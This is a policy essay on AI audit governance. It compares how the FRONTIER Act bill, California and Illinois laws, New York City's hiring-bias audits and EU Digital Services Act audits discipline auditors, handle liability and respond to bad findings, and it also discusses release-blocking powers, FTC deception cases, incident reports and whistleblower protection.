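
The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would create both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment, has the toughest discipline for auditors. Under the U.S. House's July 2026 text, the Commerce Department would have to revoke the license of an independent verification organization (IVO) if models the IVO had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk reduction. The department would not have to wait for a disaster or prove that the IVO had been careless.

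An IVO could keep its license by proving that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to act. In the earlier example of a lax biological weapons threshold, an IVO that recommended lowering the threshold from 45 successful amateurs to 10 and adding a filter would probably keep its license if the developer ignored this advice, while an IVO that accepted 45 would probably lose it.

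This rule penalizes careless approvals, but it could also encourage defensive reports. An IVO might recommend 200 corrections so that any later failure would be on the list, leaving the developer to guess which ones mattered. Requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations by urgency would help. An IVO that discovers its own mistake would have to report it within seven days, but the report could show that its earlier assessment was deficient and lead to the loss of its license. The Commerce Department might receive more honest corrections if it treated prompt ones more leniently, which may require a change to the bill.

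The department may also hesitate to use such a severe penalty if only two or three IVOs exist. After Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, prosecutors settled a 2005 tax-shelter case against KPMG for $456 million instead of seeking a conviction that might have destroyed the firm. The bill has no equivalent fine for IVOs. It forbids them from knowingly misleading anyone in a report, but the fines in that section apply only to developers. The general federal law against false statements to the government could still apply to an IVO that lied.

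The bill would also make a licensed IVO immune from federal and state claims over losses if a catastrophic risk materialized in a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the Act and the department's rules could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. The victim also could not demand documents until the judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss. A hospital that suffered only financial losses in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO's assessment had been reckless.

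The immunity covers only catastrophic risks, for which the bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as Illinois. An IVO might therefore be liable for an accident that injured 40 people but immune for one that injured 400. The immunity provision also doesn't mention the compliance auditor, so a victim could apparently sue the firm that checked whether a developer followed its framework, but not the IVO that judged whether the framework was safe.

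California's laws contain no such immunity. Under AB 1405, in the text published by CalMatters, an auditor that breaks the law's rules can be removed from the state registry and referred to the attorney general or another enforcer. The auditor first gets written notice and a reasonable chance to fix or contest the problem. A removed auditor can't sell the audits the law covers until it registers again, but the law sets no minimum wait.

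An auditor doesn't break AB 1405 just by missing a danger. The law requires auditors to use competent staff, exercise independent judgment and follow suitable industry standards where they exist, so the agency would have to show that the auditor failed to do one of these things. The law helps the agency somewhat by requiring auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for 10 years and by protecting their employees from retaliation for reporting violations. For example, a junior tester who saw a partner delete a bad result could report it to the attorney general.

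The rules for California's IVOs under SB 813 are less settled. According to the version reproduced by GovBuddy, the state agency has to write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These procedures must take into account poor documentation, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses, failures to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. The list doesn't include harm caused by a model that the IVO approved.

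| Auditor | Discipline under the law | Can a victim sue? |
|---|---|---|
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act bill | Loses its license if verified models prove inadequately safe, with the exception for ignored warnings | Only for willful misconduct, if a catastrophic risk materialized |
| Compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act bill | No license to lose | No special right and no immunity |
| Registered auditor in California | Removal from the registry and referral to an enforcer | No special right and no immunity |
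| IVO in California | Suspension or loss of its designation | No special right and no immunity |
| Auditor in Illinois | No license to lose | No special right; ordinary injury law may apply |

None of these laws gives victims a new right to sue an auditor for negligence. Where the table shows no immunity, a victim would have to rely on cases about hoists and shoes, and nobody can be sure how a court would apply them to a software audit.

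### How much liability is enough

If an auditor has little to lose, it can sell approvals cheaply and spend almost nothing on checking. But unlimited liability could drive away the auditors best able to compensate victims. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million per AI audit and, after one audit in a thousand, a court orders it to pay $10 billion. A firm that could pay the full amount would expect to lose $10 million per audit and would refuse the work. A firm with only $5 million in assets would expect to lose $5,000, because it can't pay more than it has. It would accept the work but couldn't compensate the victims.

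Assessors can withdraw quickly when they face liability, as credit rating agencies did in 2010. Congress removed a rule that had protected them from section 11 claims when companies used their ratings in offering documents. The agencies refused to let companies include the ratings, and sales of some new bonds stalled. Within days the Securities and Exchange Commission let companies leave the ratings out, so the attempt to make the agencies liable mostly failed.

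Some auditors can leave the market without harm. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing American public companies between 2001 and 2008, and that those firms had generally done worse work than the ones that stayed. AI has fewer auditors to lose, particularly those who can assess biological weapons risks, where the loss of two good teams could leave nobody qualified.

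Auditors may protect themselves with disclaimers. In 2002 a Scottish judge refused to dismiss a bank's claim against a company's auditors, partly because the auditors had not disclaimed responsibility to the bank. The accountants' institute in England and Wales soon recommended a standard paragraph in which auditors accept responsibility only to the company and its shareholders as a body. Such wording doesn't help readers judge the quality of the audit, whereas a statement that the auditor tested only English conversations lets them know not to rely on the report for Spanish ones. AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose such limitations. A law could also stop auditors from disclaiming responsibility to people who are physically injured.

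A cap on damages makes an auditor's risk easier to bear. Germany raised its limit for ordinary negligence in audits of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million in 2021, after the payment company Wirecard collapsed, and removed the limit for gross negligence. If the AI auditor in the example faced a $100 million cap, its expected loss would fall to $100,000 per audit, a tenth of its fee. But the auditor would cover only 1% of the harm from a $10 billion disaster.

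Compulsory insurance would make that $100 million available even if the auditor were small. It would also give insurers a reason to charge careless auditors more, though they may refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. The EU now requires medical device certifiers to carry liability insurance and to make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

A cap and insurance help victims only if they have a claim. The law could let anyone physically injured by a danger within the audit's scope sue the auditor for carelessness. To address causation, it could require an auditor that skipped a promised test to prove that the test would have made no difference. Auditors would respond by promising fewer tests, so this works only if the law or a regulator sets the minimum scope. With a cap and insurance, liability to injured people seems better than the FRONTIER Act's near-total immunity,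 because the cap already addresses the main argument for immunity.

Regulator inspections don't compensate anyone, but they can catch a poor audit before someone gets hurt, and they don't require a victim to prove anything. They are probably the most important of these tools for rare catastrophes, since an auditor could do careless work for 20 years without a disaster that leads to a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. The department could order some of these assessments at random and assign them to a different IVO, as Gujarat's regulator did with its back-checks on pollution auditors. It would also need its own specialists to decide which IVO was right when the two disagreed.

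## What happens after a bad finding

A careful auditor can report a serious fault and see nothing change, because auditors can't order companies to fix what they find. Two laws that require audits of algorithms have been in force long enough to show how companies and regulators respond to bad results. New York City's law on bias in hiring software has been in force since July 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms.

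### New York's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the software selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share to get the impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

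Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though not as proof. If only 35 women had advanced, the ratio would be 0.7. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the software, because the law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to fix the problem. It relies on job seekers to read the results and on employers to want better ones. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a published 0.7 could help a rejected applicant who sues, which gives a cautious employer a reason not to publish.

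The ratio can also be misleading. Suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, so the auditor left them out. If all 50 were women and the software rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If the software advanced all 50, women would have done better than men. Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all the missing applicants belonged to one group, which is an extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, 28% could have been below 0.8.

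A few audits used invented data. In one, the auditor generated applicant scores with a random-number function, so men and women would score about the same however the hiring software treated them.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Under the city's rules, the law applies if an employer relies only on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives the output, but that weight can determine whether an audit is required. An employer that gives the output the most weight needs an audit, while another using the same software does not if it gives the output the same weight as an interview.

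For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

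These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no visible report might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or might have hidden the report deep in its website. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so employers in other fields may behave differently.

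The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers were more willing to post favorable audits. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because an audit can report many ratios and counts toward the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

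Staying silent may also be cheaper. A violation costs $500 to $1,500 a day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much more.

### The city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 through June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The review, published in December 2025, found that the city's consumer and worker protection department mostly waited for complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

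The department found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software.

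Stricter enforcement might not make more results public. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits. These reviews could lead to better audits, or just to more reports that stay in law firms' files.

Wright and colleagues credit the law with creating work for algorithm auditors and making some information about hiring tools public. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior meaningfully. Relying on complaints was probably also a mistake, because rejected applicants rarely know whether software made the decision. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect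 employees.

### Europe's platform audits

The Digital Services Act requires more of a company after a bad audit. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining VLOP* that ChatGPT has passed this threshold, so these audits may soon matter directly to an AI developer.

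The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the rule that any opinion other than "positive" must come with specific recommendations and a suggested timeframe. The company then has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it will do. It can reject a recommendation but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. Google adopted such a report after Ernst & Young (EY) completed its second yearly audits in August 2025.

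Bad results are common. In the first round, published in late 2024, all 19 services except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In the second round, according to KPMG, 19 services received a negative overall opinion and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. An overall opinion is negative if the auditor finds even one violation, so these totals make the platforms look worse than the detailed results do.

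In those detailed results, KPMG (2026) sees "steady improvement". The share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. This is the best statistical defense of the system, though it comes from a firm that sells these audits. The percentages appear to leave out obligations on which auditors gave no conclusion, since the three categories add up to 100% in both rounds. The figures can therefore improve if an auditor stops giving conclusions on obligations that a platform violates.

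### Auditors who decline to judge

An auditor may give no conclusion when the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against these platforms, is already investigating the platform being audited. In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, arguing that the Commission might have contrary evidence that EY hadn't seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, answers that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip a provision for this reason, and that these provisions are often the ones that most need checking. Auditors understandably fear contradicting the regulator, but they could state their opinion and explain which evidence they lacked.

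Holznagel also found that auditors avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, so EY used Facebook's own definitions of some vague terms, such as 72 hours for "timely" handling of a user's complaint. PwC had judged Facebook's privacy controls in much the same way. Several auditors also declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

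The reports still revealed these definitions, which outsiders can now challenge. Holznagel thought one was surprisingly lenient because Facebook first blocks a repeat offender after seven violations in a year, and then only for 24 hours.

The social network X had a stricter auditor in the first round, FTI Consulting. FTI judged X's handling of systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating it, and reached negative conclusions. In one case X told FTI that it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately, but couldn't produce the assessment. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then hired a different firm, BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

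X broke no rule by changing auditors, and regular changes can protect independence. But the Act lets a platform respond to a critical report by explaining why it disagrees and then replacing the firm that wrote it. A regulator could discourage this by requiring the new auditor to follow up on every finding the previous auditor left unresolved.

In the third round, which companies were still publishing in early December 2026, FTI also rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age. The company argued that this would create privacy risks and push people toward less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument, but it has no power to settle the dispute.

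### Did the Commission use the audits?

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue for breaking the Act. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over transparency rules, and has since fined AliExpress, an online marketplace, €550 million over the sale of illegal and unsafe products. Neither case began with an audit. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, about a year before the first audit reports came out, and it was already investigating AliExpress during the first round of audits.

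The audits may still have helped the Commission's staff. Albert points out that audits can add to the factual background, although the fines rest on the Commission's own legal findings. According to Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025), regulators also read the first round of audits and risk assessments to identify the most common risks across platforms. But there is little public evidence that a bad audit leads to a penalty.

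The Commission acted much faster in a case where it threatened to stop a product. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risk of addiction. The Commission opened proceedings and warned that it might suspend the rewards program. TikTok suspended the program two days later, and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

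### Turning a recommendation into an order

A deadline for correction works best if the law also sets a consequence for missing it. Suppose an auditor finds on April 1 that the health chatbot from the earlier examples tells people with chest pain to rest. A regulator could give the company until April 15 to fix the problem and require it to turn off answers about urgent symptoms if it misses that date. The company would then lose something by delaying, even if nobody proved a violation in court.

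An auditor also needs somewhere to take a finding that the company ignores. Under American law, if a financial auditor reports to the board that management has failed to deal with a serious, probably illegal act, the board has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor has to send its report to the agency within another business day. An AI law could copy this procedure for dangers to life, with a few more days for technical checks.

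Referral to prosecutors makes most sense when a company has lied. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 after cheating on emissions tests and received a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison. But threatening a developer's engineers with prosecution when it honestly reports a weak safeguard would teach them to write less down.

Fines have to be large enough to matter. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the European maximum would be $1.2 billion. Illinois's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation would be 0.015% of that revenue, or about an hour and 20 minutes of sales. But a bad audit opinion is not enough to impose the European fine, because the regulator still has to investigate and prove that the company violated the Act.

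An audit report can help a regulator even when a bad finding triggers no automatic penalty. The law firm Cooley warns developers that Illinois's audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" because they can expose gaps between written policies and actual practice. From the public's perspective, helping regulators find these gaps is one of the main reasons to require the audits.

### Who can stop a release

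Fines and lawsuits are poor remedies for a catastrophe because they come afterward. The strongest power is therefore the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable models before their release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

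In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that a "mandatory" evaluation of this kind is closer to advice. She accepts that it would work for most risks, since the findings would be public and the company would remain liable for severe harm. She objects to relying on it for catastrophic risks, because neither publicity nor damages can undo a disaster.

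She is also concerned that the deadline would weaken the rule when CAISI was busy. If CAISI could finish 12 evaluations a year and developers submitted 30 models a year, OpenAI's proposal could let 18 models go on sale each year without a completed evaluation. But if every developer had to wait indefinitely, 18 models would be in the queue after one year and 36 after two. Khan suggests funding CAISI properly or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. CAISI could also evaluate the most capable models first, so that staff shortages mainly affected the less dangerous ones.

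Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published one modeled on aviation regulation. It would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. In his November essay, Amodei went further and called for government power to block risky training, although he opposes a general pause.

| | What the company must do about a bad finding | Can the government stop the product? |
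|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Publish a summary | Not because of a bad ratio |
| Digital Services Act | Follow the recommendations or explain why not | Yes, in urgent or extreme cases |
| OpenAI's federal proposal | Publish the finding and its response | No |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Respond to the assessor and the government | Yes, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | Pass the tests before release | Yes, if the model fails |

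Blocking training has an advantage over blocking release, because a company can use a finished model internally, and thieves can steal it, even if it is never released. But the evidence for blocking training is weaker, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A regulator would have to judge from earlier models, the company's plans and its security. The regulator could more easily justify blocking a training run because the company had failed to fix known security holes than because an official expected the model to be dangerous.

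### Delay and political misuse

Any power to block a model's release can also do harm. Patients might go without a useful medical model while it waits for review, and a startup could run out of money during a delay that a large competitor would barely notice. In its proposal, OpenAI warns against a "single institutional gatekeeper", and Khan agrees that keeping a government censor out of a company's release decisions is a legitimate aim.

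Political misuse is a serious risk with AI models, because they answer questions about politics. An administration could delay a model whose answers it disliked and give safety as the reason. It could also approve a dangerous model from a company it favored. Europe's experience suggests that even a modest penalty will draw accusations of misuse. Albert observes that American officials who accuse Europe of censorship could use the fine on X as evidence, even though it was for basic transparency failures.

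A regulator may also fail to use its power to block a product. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second plane crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. The agency grounded the fleet three days later, after many other countries had done so.

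These problems are more a reason to limit the power than to withhold it. The Digital Services Act offers a model for extreme cases. If a violation continues, causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, authorities can ask a national court to restrict access to the service for four weeks. The court can allow extensions.

An American law could similarly let officials stop a release for four weeks if a model failed a published test for a catastrophic risk. They would have to give written reasons and get a judge's approval for any extension. An official who disliked a model's politics would then need to show a court which test the model had failed. This protection is imperfect because judges often defer to the government on national security, and some of the evidence would be classified. It also wouldn't help if an official refused to act, so the law could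 require the agency to publish its reasons whenever it allows a release against its own evaluators' advice.

Most bad findings don't justify such a strong power. For the health chatbot, a short deadline and an order to turn off one kind of answer would protect people with much less disruption.

### Private lawsuits

When a regulator doesn't act, injured people can sue, but they have to use other laws because New York City's law, like Illinois's, gives them no right to sue over a violation. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that a software company's screening tools discriminated against older people, among others. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a nationwide group of applicants. The bias audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 don't cover age, so even a perfect audit would not have detected the alleged age discrimination.

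One advantage of lawsuits over audits is that the injured person chooses which question to ask. But a case can take years, and most rejected applicants don't know they have a case.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

A company can also break the law by making misleading claims about an audit. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

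The FTC has used this power against a certifier. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked each site every year. The FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped the check more than 1,000 times, and the company agreed to pay $200,000. The FTC has also acted against exaggerated claims about AI. In 2025 it alleged that Workado had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent testing put its accuracy at 53% on general text.

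Audit results are easy to exaggerate in the same way. Gerchick and colleagues found a hiring software vendor that said its bias audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", which no audit of sex and race alone could show. If the health chatbot's company advertised its product as "independently audited for safety" when the auditor had only confirmed that a testing procedure existed, the FTC would have a reasonable case. "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague to be deceptive, but a promise to test every model before release is specific enough to check.

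The FTC's 2026 inquiries could lead to cases of this kind. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency was relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. A subpoena demands evidence without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and the inquiries appear to concern safety in general more than any particular audit claim. But if the documents show that a company knew of incidents that contradicted its public assurances, a deception case would be the obvious next step.

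Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, though many state consumer laws let them bring similar claims. A company can avoid the risk of deception claims by promising less, so deception law works better where another law requires the company to publish its safety measures.

### Incident reports as a check on the audit

An audit describes a product during a limited period, but incident reports keep arriving afterward. Illinois usually requires these reports within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

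A regulator can compare later reports of dangerous answers with the audit. Suppose an auditor held 3,000 conversations about chest pain with a chatbot and found no dangerous answers, which suggests a failure rate below about 0.1%. Over the next six months, the chatbot has a million such conversations, and doctors confirm 5,000 dangerous answers. The failure rate is then at least 0.5%. At that rate, 3,000 conversations without a dangerous answer would be almost impossible. Either the auditor's questions were unlike those of real users or the company changed the product. The regulator should order a new test and ask the auditor to explain the difference.

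The comparison is less reliable in the other direction, because few reports may mean either that few people got hurt or that users didn't realize the advice was wrong. Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, are especially hard to monitor because the developer can't see how people use them.

The definition of an incident also matters. Khan points out that in 2022 Congress required companies to report serious cyberattacks, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which attacks counted. A law covering ordinary products such as the health chatbot would need a lower threshold than Illinois's, perhaps any death or hospital admission that a doctor reasonably links to a chatbot's answer.

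### Whistleblowers

Employees often learn of a problem before an auditor does. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% to light and auditors 10%. The study covered only known cases, so it doesn't show how many frauds auditors prevented, but it suggests that a clean audit shouldn't lead a regulator to ignore an employee's complaint.

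An employee can tell an auditor or regulator which document to request. In the chatbot example, a nurse on the red team could reveal that a report with 30 dangerous conversations existed.

Illinois and California protect some employees of AI developers who report safety concerns, but whether a worried person will take the risk depends on the details. Khan notes that OpenAI's federal proposal would protect reports of "severe risks" without defining them, so an employee would have to guess whether a court would consider a risk severe. The nurse might also lack protection if she worked for an outside testing firm, or if the law covered only catastrophic risks. A better rule would protect contractors as well as employees when they report any danger to life that they reasonably believe is real, even if they turn out to be wrong.
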